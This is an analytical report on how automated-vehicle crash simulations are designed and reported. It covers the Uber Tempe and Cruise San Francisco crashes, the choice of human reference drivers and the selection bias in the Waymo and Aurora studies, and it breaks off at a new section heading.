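At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's software approached at about 44 mph and hit her at 39 mph. The safety operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB's timeline shows what the software was doing as the car approached.

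| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman; the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected an unknown object; the system treated it as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Classification changed to bicycle, first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
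| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; the system planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle fully in the car's path; the system recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The hold ended; the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second hold because it worried about false alarms. After the hold, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely.

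The log shows where the car and the woman were, but not when a human could first have seen her, and the evidence on that point varied widely. On video from the car's forward-facing cameras, she appears only about two seconds before impact. The NTSB judged that the street had been considerably brighter than the footage suggested. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet (194 metres). The driver was going 5 mph and knew what to look for, so that distance is best treated as an upper limit. Using the logged positions, investigators found a clear line of sight for the whole 5.6 seconds.

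Suppose an attentive driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the woman became visible two seconds before impact, the driver hits her at roughly 36 mph. If she became visible 5.6 seconds before impact, the driver stops nearly 50 metres short of her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, whereas anyone who took the video at face value would have concluded that it was close to unavoidable.

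Volvo had fitted the SUV with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of the woman's path, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. In 17 of them, braking delayed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

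Running 20 paths was better than running one, since small differences in the pedestrian's walk decided the outcome. But all 20 assumed ideal sensors, a straight path and a constant walking speed. The variations therefore cover uncertainty about the pedestrian but not the possibility that the system would have recognised her late in the dark. The NTSB also says Volvo's system can cut speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian. From about 43 mph, that would leave at least 15 mph, yet the simulation had impacts below 10 mph. The NTSB does not explain the difference.

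Uber fed the crash's sensor data to a revised version of its software from September 2018. It reported that the new version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. When braking began, the car was about 76 metres from the point of collision. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of only about 2.6 metres per second squared, well under half the software's braking limit. So if the new software did recognise her when Uber said, the car would have stopped in time despite any reasonable error in the braking or the positions.

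The simulation is good evidence that the fault could be fixed, but poor evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had changed the software partly in response to this crash. For the same reason, Schwall and colleagues kept each car's original software in the Phoenix reruns. The newest version incorporated lessons from those takeovers, and they wrote that using it "could be misleading".

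Rerunning one crash also doesn't show any side effects of the repair. Software that brakes more readily will avoid more pedestrians, but it may also brake hard for shadows and plastic bags. Uber had introduced the one-second hold because it was worried about such false alarms. It told the NTSB that removing the hold had not increased them, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, while the Tempe cars had driven at up to 45 mph. To show that the fleet was safe, Uber would have needed to run the revised software through many other scenes, including many where the right response was to keep driving.

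Both companies had something to gain. Uber wanted to resume testing on public roads, and did so in December 2018. Volvo's result suggested that its product would have saved the woman's life if Uber's system had not been in control. However, Volvo itself had enabled the automatic switch-off, and both companies had considered the two systems incompatible. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists three people in the group that examined the car's automation: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's automated driving division and a senior technical adviser from Volvo. Their expertise was hard to replace, but each simulation came from a company with a member in the group.

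The NTSB's main conclusions did not depend on either simulation. It used video, phone records and company documents to identify the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. It also found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. That would be true even if the system had avoided hitting the woman in far fewer than 17 of the 20 variations.

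### Reporting a range of impact speeds

In another invented crash, a distracted driver hits a pedestrian without braking. We want to know what would have happened with a driver who responds in one second. Three inputs are uncertain:

- The event data recorder gives 12 metres per second, accurate to within 4%, so the speed was between 11.5 and 12.5.
- A security camera takes five frames a second. The pedestrian is missing from the frame 1.8 seconds before impact and present in the next one, so they came into view between 1.8 and 1.6 seconds before.
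- Nobody has tested the road. As the car never braked, the crash itself gives no clue to the friction, and we use Davis's range of 0.45 to 1.0.

If the pedestrian was in view for time T, the distance is vT, and the formula becomes u² = v² − 2av(T − 1). With the middle value of each range, the replacement driver hits the pedestrian at 11 mph. To get a distribution of impact speeds, a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the speed, and repeats this many thousands of times. The calculation treats every value within a range as equally likely and assumes that the pedestrian stays in the car's path. The last column shows the results if investigators then test the road and find that the friction is between 0.70 and 0.80.

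| Outcome | Road not tested | Road tested |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in time | 22% | 4% |
| Hits at under 10 mph | 22% | 44% |
| Hits at 10 to 15 mph | 28% | 51% |
| Hits at over 15 mph | 28% | 1% |

The road test barely changes the middle estimate, which falls from 11 mph to 10. But it cuts the chance that the driver would have stopped from more than one in five to one in 25, and almost rules out an impact above 15 mph. If a company had reported only "11 mph" before the test, readers would not have known that both outcomes were still plausible, or that an afternoon's work at the scene could largely resolve that uncertainty.

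No measurement of the crash can supply the one-second response time. If the road has been tested and the other inputs are set to their middle values, a driver who responds in 0.8 seconds stops in time, and one who takes 1.2 seconds hits the pedestrian at 17 mph.

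## Choosing the human to compare with

The result depends heavily on the replacement driver, so a company that picks the driver after the crash can often find one who would have done worse than its car.

### Four candidates

Most comparisons use one of four human drivers, and each supports a different claim.

| Comparison driver | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| The person actually involved | The replacement would have prevented this crash, or this set of crashes |
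| The average driver | Replacing human drivers with the system would reduce crashes |
| An always-attentive driver | The system responds to sudden conflicts at least as well as somebody who is watching |
| A competent and careful driver | A reasonable person could, or could not, have prevented the crash |

Comparing with the person involved requires the fewest assumptions, because the crash shows what that person did. But it works only where a human was driving, and it starts from a list of human failures. In the Chandler study of fatal crashes, every original driver had crashed, so any replacement that avoided some of the collisions would look like an improvement. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that automated cars may get into conflicts that such a list doesn't include. They also note that police reported many of the Chandler drivers as impaired, which makes them an easy standard to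 beat.

"The average driver" can mean a driver with an average response time or one with an average crash record, and the first is much safer. In the invented crash from the start of this report, a driver has to respond within about 0.8 seconds to stop in time. Suppose that nine drivers in ten respond in 0.6 seconds and the tenth, who is looking at a phone, takes 2 seconds. The average is 0.74 seconds. A driver who always took that long would never hit the pedestrian, but this group would hit the pedestrian one time in ten, at 27 mph, without braking. A claim about replacing human drivers therefore needs a comparison with the full range of responses, including the slow ones.

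Removing crashes that involved distraction from the statistics doesn't give the crash rate of an attentive driver. Scanlon and colleagues cite research in which drivers who were not using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting, so subtracting the phone crashes would overstate how safe people would be without phones.

The competent and careful driver is the only one of the four whose definition covers driving before an emergency as well as during it, which is why Koopman preferred it for the Santa Monica crash. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, define careful as recognising a risk in time and competent as handling the car well once the situation is critical. They warn that a reference driver who is too careful would make automated cars so cautious that they become less useful as transport.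 Recordings of ordinary traffic can't determine how much caution is enough, so someone has to decide.

### How NIEON responds

Many older reference models assume a fixed response time for the driver. Scanlon and colleagues object that people respond sooner or later depending on how a threat develops. In NIEON, Waymo's model of an always-attentive driver, the driver responds after changing their mind about what is happening. For example, an oncoming car is waiting to turn left at a junction, and a driver going straight expects it to keep waiting. When the car begins to move, evidence against that expectation builds up until the driver accepts that the car is turning, and acts.

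The model turns this into a calculation:

1. A library of scenarios states what the driver expects at first in each type of conflict, and what the surprising alternative is.
2. The annotators' marks for the start and end of the surprising evidence give the ramp-up time, which is the interval between them.
3. A statistical model, fitted to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the conflict, converts the ramp-up time into a single response time.
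4. The simulated driver then brakes, or brakes and swerves.

Braking builds up at 30 metres per second cubed to a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared, which takes 0.28 seconds. This gradual build-up adds about as much stopping distance as a response 0.14 seconds slower would. To swerve, the model steers towards a point 4 metres to the side of its original path. The point is 2 metres plus one second's travel ahead, or 14 metres for a car travelling at 12 metres per second. The study simulated braking alone and braking with a swerve to each side, and discarded swerves that left the road or hit something fixed, such as a raised kerb.

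The driver modeled by NIEON is always looking toward the danger when it appears, while even a good human driver may be checking a mirror or glancing at a side street.

### The 16 conflicts

Scanlon and colleagues ran both the software and NIEON through the sixteen Chandler reruns that required urgent braking or steering. The last row of the table shows injury risk relative to the original fatal crashes.

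| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided in all 16 conflicts | 12 | 10 |
| Avoided in 7 pedestrian, cyclist and head-on conflicts | 7 | 7 |
| Avoided in 9 intersection conflicts | 5 | 3 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The difference in collisions avoided comes from two conflicts, each involving a vehicle turning left. In the other 14, the software and the modelled human either both avoided the collision or both had one. If the software and the modelled human were equally good, those two conflicts would still both favour Waymo a quarter of the time by chance.

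The injury results are more consistent. NIEON had six collisions, all with vehicles turning left, and the software had a lower risk of serious injury in each, mainly because it responded earlier. But the six involve much the same manoeuvre, and NIEON's result in each depends on a single predicted response time. In three, it had not begun to brake or steer before the impact. A slightly faster or slower response might have narrowed or widened the gap. Scanlon and colleagues suggest trying other response times in later work, which would show how consistently the software has the lower risk.

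All four authors worked for Waymo, which also built the software, the simulator and the model of the human. Some of their choices made the test fairer. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the reconstructions or why. The simulator also gave every part of Waymo's software a delay near the slow end of its normal range (the 95th percentile), although the parts are unlikely to all be that slow at once.

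The study is reasonable evidence that the software responded about as well as an attentive person, and perhaps better, in this small set of conflicts. A stronger test would be for someone outside the company to run NIEON on emergencies that real attentive drivers had faced and check whether it brakes when they did. Researchers in Sweden and Britain have done this for two other models that carry more legal weight.

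### The two drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets approval conditions for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway without a human steering or braking. The systems must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. An annex applies this standard by simulating a human driver in three situations: another vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead moves out of the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, it counts as preventable and the automated system must avoid it too. Otherwise, the system only has to limit the damage.

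The annex offers two simulated humans. When another vehicle cuts in, the first one works like this:

- It notices the vehicle once its centre has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its own lane.
- It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
- It brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is under 2 seconds.
- It reaches full braking, about 7.6 metres per second squared, in 0.6 seconds.

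According to Wang and colleagues, the model's numbers came from emergency braking experiments with trained drivers in Japan, which is some reason to treat it as a competent driver. Its weakness is that 1.15 seconds pass before it brakes, however fast the other vehicle is moving, so the other car gets further across when it swerves faster. A car drifting sideways at 1 metre per second moves 1.15 metres in that time, and one swerving at 2 metres per second moves 2.3 metres.

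The second model tries to add the careful part. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, argued that earlier models either did nothing or braked fully, whereas defensive drivers slow gently to stay out of emergencies. Their model first checks whether the other vehicle, at its current sideways speed, would reach the car's path before the car has passed it. If so, it calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score, P, rises above zero when the gap would be too short for a comfortable stop if the other vehicle braked hard. The critical score, C, rises above zero when a collision threatens even if the other vehicle holds its speed. After a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, the model begins to brake at a rate, in metres per second squared, of

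4P if C is zero, or 4 + 2C if C is above zero

so it never brakes harder than 6.

The drivers in the two models can behave very differently in the same traffic. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) and gaining on another car 60 metres ahead in the next lane, which is travelling at 25 metres per second. Both cars are 4.5 metres long, and the sideways gap between them is 1.5 metres. The driver in the second model sees a risk as soon as the other car drifts towards their own faster than about 11 centimetres per second, which can easily happen without a lane change. That driver then brakes at about 3.5 metres per second squared, although a collision would be 12 seconds away. The driver in the first model does not react until the other car is less than 10 metres ahead. Whether a crash counts as preventable could therefore depend on which model is used.

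### Testing the models on real drivers

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) compared both models with human drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from the SHRP2 recordings of ordinary American drivers. In each, another vehicle cut in and the driver braked in time. They replaced the driver's braking with each model's in turn, so the car kept a constant speed until the model braked, while the other vehicle repeated its recorded path.

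| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Braked later than the real driver | 27 | 10 |
| Braked earlier than the real driver | 7 | 28 |
| Median difference from the real driver | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The first model crashed in three of the 38 events, but 14 of the 38 ended without contact even when Olleja and colleagues simulated them with no braking. The model therefore crashed in three of the 24 events in which braking mattered. In all three, the other vehicle was moving sideways quickly, which is when a fixed delay does the most harm. Under the regulation's logic, a developer whose automated system crashed in the same three events could argue that no competent and careful human would have avoided them, even though three ordinary American drivers did.

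The second model avoided every crash, but partly by braking at things people ignore. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the real driver, and in one it braked for a vehicle still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues describe how this could make the standard too strict. If a car drifts slightly, straightens, and then suddenly swerves across, the model avoids a crash because it already slowed down at the first drift. An automated system that doesn't avoid the crash then fails the standard, even though a careful person might have crashed too.

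Braking earlier than these drivers is not necessarily a fault, since nobody selected them for being careful. Two-thirds were under 35. In a 2024 preprint of the study, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman argued that the group was probably closer to average drivers, or even to worse ones, than to competent and careful ones. If so, a good model should brake before they did, and the first model's lateness is a more serious fault. The evidence against the second model is what it braked for, and the everyday traffic data support that evidence. According to Olleja and colleagues, Mattas and colleagues' own study found that the model often reacted to vehicles that never crossed the lane marking.

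The test covers only one type of conflict, leaves out events in which the driver steered away, and relies on positions that the researchers measured from video. Volvo Cars provided part of Markkula's funding. Still, the test shows that a driver model that a regulation calls "competent and careful" can crash where ordinary people didn't. Olleja and colleagues recommend making future models sensitive to urgency and suggest considering NIEON's surprise-based approach, which they didn't test.

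A poor model of the human distorts a result more when the human contributes more to the outcome. Bärgman, Boda and Dozza (2017), in *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes*, reran 34 rear-end crashes with two safety systems added to the car, one that warned the driver of a collision and one that braked automatically. Switching to a conceptually different driver model greatly changed the share of crashes that the warning prevented, because a warning works only if the driver reacts. The switch made little difference to automatic braking. When a company claims that its car beat a simulated human, the human's performance comes entirely from the model, so the claim is at least as sensitive to a poor model as the result for warnings.

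### A comparison that changed during the crash

Even a well-chosen comparison is of little use if it changes partway through the event. On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in the lane next to a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and knocked her into the taxi's path. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the investigation included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

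Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together this timeline from the two reports.

| Seconds before the taxi hit her | What happened | Taxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | She entered the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| 7.7 | The taxi predicted that she would cross its lane, and kept accelerating | not given |
| 5.3 | She left the taxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| 4.7 | She stopped in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | not given |
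| 2.9 | The Nissan hit her | 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 | She entered the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 | The taxi sent commands to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hit her | 18.6 mph |

According to Koopman, Exponent found that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. The arithmetic is plausible, since a car travelling at 18.4 mph and braking at 8 metres per second squared can stop within 21.5 feet if the brakes take hold in just under 0.3 seconds. No ordinary driver responds that fast, but a computer might, and the industry often promotes automated cars as quick to react.

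Koopman argues that Exponent changed its standard of comparison as the event went on. When the taxi accelerated towards a woman in a crosswalk, Exponent treated it as a highly capable robot that could confidently predict she would be gone by the time it arrived. When the taxi failed to predict that the Nissan would hit her, and then lost track of her, Exponent treated it as an immature robot that could not be expected to handle something so unusual. When it braked late, Exponent compared it with a reasonable human, who could not have reacted in time. Once the woman was under the taxi, Exponent again treated it as an immature robot, one that could not interpret its own camera images.

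Applying any one of these standards throughout would have revealed a fault somewhere. A highly capable robot would have braked at 0.78 seconds. A reasonable human would probably not have sped up towards a person in a crosswalk (California law requires drivers to slow down) and would not have driven on after hitting somebody.

This is Koopman's interpretation of a heavily redacted document, and he is a frequent critic of the industry. Exponent also disclosed the unfavourable findings. It made the statement about braking at 0.78 seconds itself, and it acknowledged that an attentive human would have stopped to investigate after the impact. An engineer may have good reasons to ask both what this design could do and what a person could have done, but those are separate questions, and each needs an answer for the whole event, from the crosswalk to the final stop.

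### What the simulated human may know

A comparison can also be unfair to the human, as the investigation of US Airways Flight 1549 showed. On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived. Investigators asked whether he could have reached a runway.

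The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes 20 attempts in an engineering simulator to reach LaGuardia or Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey. Each run began just before the engines lost thrust. Investigators discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults. The other 15 had the following results when the pilots turned towards the airport immediately.

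| Destination | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |

The pilots in the simulator knew what was about to happen and where they were supposed to go, so the first row alone doesn't show that the captain landed in a river with a runway within reach. The real crew had to work out what had failed, whether either engine would restart, and which landing places were left. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines because he couldn't tell how badly the birds had damaged them. About a minute passed before the captain told controllers that the plane might end up in the Hudson.

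To allow for this, investigators had a pilot wait 35 seconds before turning back to runway 13, and the landing failed. One run is weak evidence, particularly as two of the seven immediate turns to that runway had also failed, but the physics supports the result. The airline's checklist gives an average descent of 1,600 feet per minute without engines, and a glide of about 2.5 miles for each 1,000 feet of height. By those figures, the plane would lose more than 900 feet in 35 seconds, or over 2 miles of range, and the nearest LaGuardia runway was already about 4.5 miles away. Runs with delays of 10, 20 and 30 seconds would have shown roughly when it became too late to turn back.

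The NTSB concluded that ditching had offered the best chance of survival. Apart from the simulator results, its reasons were that a direct return would have crossed Manhattan and that the captain could not have changed his mind after turning back.

In general, a simulated human may know only what the real one could have known at that moment. The simulation should therefore include time for noticing, understanding and deciding. The length of this delay is an assumption, so the simulation should be run with several values. Boeing's assumptions about how quickly 737 MAX pilots would respond to a fault raise a similar problem.

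The rule also means that an analyst can't take away knowledge that a real person would have had. In the Cruise crash, the Nissan hit the pedestrian in full view of the taxi's camera, so an attentive person in the driver's seat would probably have seen it. Suppose this person takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the analyst counts the response time from when the pedestrian enters the taxi's lane, the driver hits her before braking. If the analyst counts it from when the Nissan hits her, 2.1 seconds earlier, the driver stops about 7 metres short of her.

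## Choosing the scenarios

To show that its cars are safer than human drivers in general, a company has to rerun many events in simulation, and its choice of events can determine the result in advance. Waymo used a strict rule to choose fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Even so, the study's headline percentages are weak evidence of whether the software drives better than an average person.

### Every fatal crash in one city

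*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. The researchers replaced the first two road users to collide in each crash with Waymo's software, one at a time, so a single crash could supply two reruns. The table shows how many cases were left after each exclusion.

| Condition for staying in the study | What remained |
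|---|---|
| Fatal crash in Chandler, 2008 to 2017 | 107 crashes |
| Authorities supplied the records | 92 crashes |
| The road had not changed substantially | 91 crashes, with 166 road users |
| The road user was driving a car or other light vehicle without a trailer | 110 road users |
| Waymo had a usable map, and the speed limit was 45 mph or less | 91 road users, in 72 crashes |

Most of the exclusions are hard to object to. The fourth row removes 29 motorcyclists, 17 pedestrians, 4 cyclists, 4 heavy vehicles and 2 vehicles with trailers, because Waymo's software could not have taken their place. Pedestrians and cyclists stayed in the reruns as people the software might hit. The 45 mph limit matched the roads where Waymo's driverless cars then operated. *Replaying real life*, Waymo's summary for the public, explains that the company stopped at 2017 because later crashes might not yet have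 had complete records.

| | Software replaces the initiator | Software replaces the responder |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | 52 | 39 |
| Collision avoided | 52 (100%) | 32 (82%) |
| Collision less severe | 0 | 4 (10%) |
| Collision unchanged | 0 | 3 (8%) |

In the four less severe collisions, another vehicle turned left across the software's path. In the three unchanged ones, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind.

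A complete list like this guards well against cherry-picking. The crashes came from state records, so Waymo could not leave out one that its software handled badly without breaking a rule that readers can check. Scanlon and colleagues also ran every case five times and reported the worst result. Where they didn't know when a traffic light had changed, they tried timings half a second apart and again kept the worst result.

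Publishing the count at each stage also lets readers test how much missing cases could change the result. Scanlon and colleagues reported that 15 crashes lacked records, and nobody knows how the software would have done in them. Under the extreme assumption that each would have added one responder rerun and the software would have avoided none of the collisions, the 82% would fall to 59%.

Waymo was less careful in its public summary. It wrote that the software had prevented or softened "100% of crashes", apart from those in which another vehicle hit its car from behind. That excludes all three unchanged collisions and counts the four milder ones as successes. There is a case for treating rear-end crashes separately, since a car waiting at a red light can do little about the driver behind it. The full breakdown appears further down the same page.

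### Why a complete list of crashes is still biased

A list of crashes contains only the conflicts in which somebody failed. It leaves out the many similar conflicts that drivers get through without a crash, which are never reported to the police.

Suppose human drivers face 1,000,000 conflicts and fail once in every 1,000, which produces 1,000 crashes. If we put an equally good replacement driver into those 1,000 situations, it will also fail once in every 1,000, so we should expect one crash. A company could truthfully report that the replacement avoided 99.9% of the crashes. But over all 1,000,000 conflicts, the replacement would also crash 1,000 times, nearly always in situations where the human drivers did not.

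That example makes every conflict equally difficult, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that 500 of the crashes come from 10,000 hard conflicts, in which drivers fail 5% of the time, and the other 500 come from the remaining 990,000 conflicts, in which drivers fail about once in 2,000. The equally good driver now repeats about 25 of the hard crashes and almost none of the easy ones, so still avoids more than 97% of the total. The table adds a driver who fails half as often in every conflict and one who fails three times as often.

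| Replacement driver | Share of the 1,000 crashes avoided | Crashes in all 1,000,000 conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many failures | 98.7% | 500 |
| Equally good | 97.5% | 1,000 |
| Three times as many failures | 92.4% | 3,000 |

The worst of these drivers would triple the number of crashes, and could still advertise having avoided 92% of the old ones.

In general, if conflict i ends in a crash with probability pᵢ, an equally good replacement repeats a share of the crashes equal to

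Σpᵢ² / Σpᵢ

This assumes that the two drivers fail independently once the conflict has begun, as they would if each crash came from a glance away at the wrong moment. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) gives some support for this in rear-end crashes, noting that the same behaviour by the car in front can end in a near-crash or a crash, depending on how quickly and how hard the driver behind brakes. At the other extreme, some conflicts would end in a crash whoever was driving. If all 1,000 crashes were of that kind, the replacement would avoid none of them, and the bias would disappear.

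Waymo's software scored 82% in the responder role. A driver exactly as good as the average Chandler driver would get the same score only if the average pᵢ across the crashes were 18%. Fatal crashes may well come from conflicts that hard, since many involve somebody speeding through a red light or turning at the last moment. Without knowing how hard the conflicts were, we can't tell from the 82% whether the software was better or worse than the average Chandler driver.

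The 100% score for initiators is even less informative, because a mediocre system could achieve it. Thirteen of the 52 original drivers ran a red light, nine drifted out of their lane, and most of the others turned left in front of traffic. Ordinary drivers avoid these mistakes nearly all the time, so almost any replacement would have prevented nearly all 52 crashes. The reruns do show that the software stops at red lights and stays in its lane under the simulated conditions, and a failure to do so would have been alarming.

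The same bias would favour humans if somebody simulated average human drivers in the situations where an automated car had crashed. The humans would avoid most of those crashes, so each side could produce a study in which it appeared far safer than the other.

### Correcting the bias

One remedy is to run a reference driver through the same crashes, as Waymo later did with NIEON in the 16 conflicts that required urgent action. The comparison should focus on failures. In the example above, the percentages avoided all look excellent, but the three drivers repeat about 13, 25 and 76 crashes, in the same proportions as their true crash totals. The proportions match only because I assumed that every driver finds the same conflicts hard. A system with a weakness that humans don't share would still look better than it is, because few of the conflicts that expose the weakness would be on the list.

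A better remedy is to sample conflicts whether or not they ended in a crash. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a Waymo programme that partly does this. Its thousands of scenarios come from crash records, recordings of ordinary driving and Waymo's own road tests. However, the programme covers only conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent braking or steering, so it doesn't test whether Waymo's car would start a conflict itself.

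In *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*, Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024) add more crash data to solve a different problem, which is that detailed crash databases overrepresent severe crashes. One American database includes only crashes after which a vehicle was towed, and a German one only those that injured somebody. Wu and colleagues combined these with SHRP2's recordings of everyday driving, weighted the cases to match the full range of crash severity in the United States, and generated 5,000 simulated rear-end crashes. The simulations represent minor crashes much better, but a driver still failed in every scenario.

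Near misses can help with the shortage of data. With N observations and a crash probability of p, the relative standard error of an estimated crash rate is about 1/√(Np). Li and colleagues propose adding high-risk events that did not end in a crash. If these occur with probability α, the error shrinks to about 1/√(N(p + α)). For example, 10,000 conflicts with one crash per 1,000 give an error of 32%. If near misses are 20 times as common as crashes, including them cuts this to 7%. But the 7% applies to the combined rate of crashes and near misses. To convert that into a crash rate, an analyst has to know what fraction of near misses turn into crashes, which could differ for an automated car.

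*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) sets two conditions for a simulated test that estimates a crash rate directly. Simulated drivers must behave like real ones from moment to moment, and dangerous events must occur at the real rate. Models built from everyday recordings often fail the second condition because the recordings contain so few emergencies. The researchers therefore use studies of what causes crashes to add human errors, such as dangerous cut-ins and running red lights.

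A tester can still save time by running hard cases more often than they really occur, provided that the results for each kind of case are weighted by its real frequency. In the earlier example, hard conflicts make up 1% of the total, and 5% of them end in a crash, compared with about 0.05% of the other conflicts. Weighting the two rates by 1% and 99% gives the true rate of one crash per 1,000 conflicts. Aviation engineers use encounter models, which generate random meetings between aircraft, for a similar purpose.

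*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test of this kind on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, at Mcity, a University of Michigan test track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate the paper gives for an average human. That ratio depends on the background traffic making mistakes as often as real drivers do, but a modest error in the traffic model could not explain such a large gap. The test also exposed a fault that a fixed list of merging scenarios could easily have missed, because it appeared only when a merging vehicle was in a particular position relative to the car.

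Footage of ordinary driving can also be used to check a simulator. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a test for neural networks that generate driving video. The test uses 100 accident scenes to check whether a network produces the collision that followed, and 150 collision-free clips to check whether it generates collisions that never happened. Fifty of the collision-free clips come from the same collection as the accident videos, to catch a network that has learned to produce a crash whenever footage looks like that collection.

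### Crashes that the new system would cause

An automated car can fail in ways that human drivers don't. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's previous positions whenever it reclassified her, and Cruise's taxi pulled over with a woman trapped underneath. A study that starts from human crashes is unlikely to find either problem. Scanlon and colleagues note that other drivers might also misjudge what an automated car is about to do or behave differently around it. They say their results "should not be viewed as a comprehensive safety impact estimate". Waymo looks for new kinds of failure through hazard analysis, large simulated deployments and road tests with trained drivers.

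An overall estimate has to subtract the crashes a system causes from the ones it prevents. Suppose a system prevents all 1,000 human crashes in the example but crashes in 1 in 2,000 of the 999,000 conflicts that humans handled safely. It then causes about 500 new crashes, so the total falls by about half. Rerunning only the human crashes would have shown a 100% reduction.

### Aurora's truck simulations

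Aurora, which develops automated trucks, did a similar exercise with crashes on the highway between Dallas and Houston. *Preventing fatal collisions* (Beuse, 2023), a post on the company's website, reports that Aurora recreated fatal crashes from 2018 to 2022 involving human-driven trucks of the heaviest class. Beuse writes that Aurora's system would have prevented the collision in all 29 cases where it could have been driving the initiating vehicle. Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023) gives the starting number as 32 crashes and describes the 29 as those relevant to Aurora's commercial operations. Neither article describes the other three.

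Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024) uses a looser method. It covers 14 fatal crashes on I-5 in Sacramento County, California, with the software taking various positions in each scene.

| | Waymo, Chandler | Aurora, Texas | Aurora, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting list | 107 crashes | 32 crashes | 14 crashes |
| Reasons for exclusions | Listed with counts | Described in general terms | None given |
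| Role of the software | Initiator and responder | Initiator | Various |
| Reported result | Avoided 52 of 52 as initiator and 32 of 39 as responder | Avoided all 29 | Would not have caused any of the collisions |

Aurora's perfect score in Texas corresponds to Waymo's perfect score in the initiator role, which is the easier half of the test. Beuse reports no figure for how often Aurora's truck would have avoided a crash that someone else started. That figure would be more informative, because heavy trucks need a long distance to stop.

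The California result is a weaker claim, since a truck can be in a fatal collision without causing it. Aurora also changed some of the events. In one crash, a car hit a pedestrian standing in the lane beside a disabled vehicle. In the simulation, Aurora's truck comes down a ramp and has to avoid the pedestrian while merging with other traffic. Aurora considers this version harder, and it may be a useful test, but it no longer shows what would have happened in the original crash. The post ends with a disclaimer that details may differ.

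These were short posts for the public, and Aurora may have more complete, unpublished analyses. Aurora published the California post while the state was considering rules for automated trucks, and used it to urge policymakers not to "close the door on this technology". The post deserves the weight of an argument from an interested party.

### Other ways to select a good result

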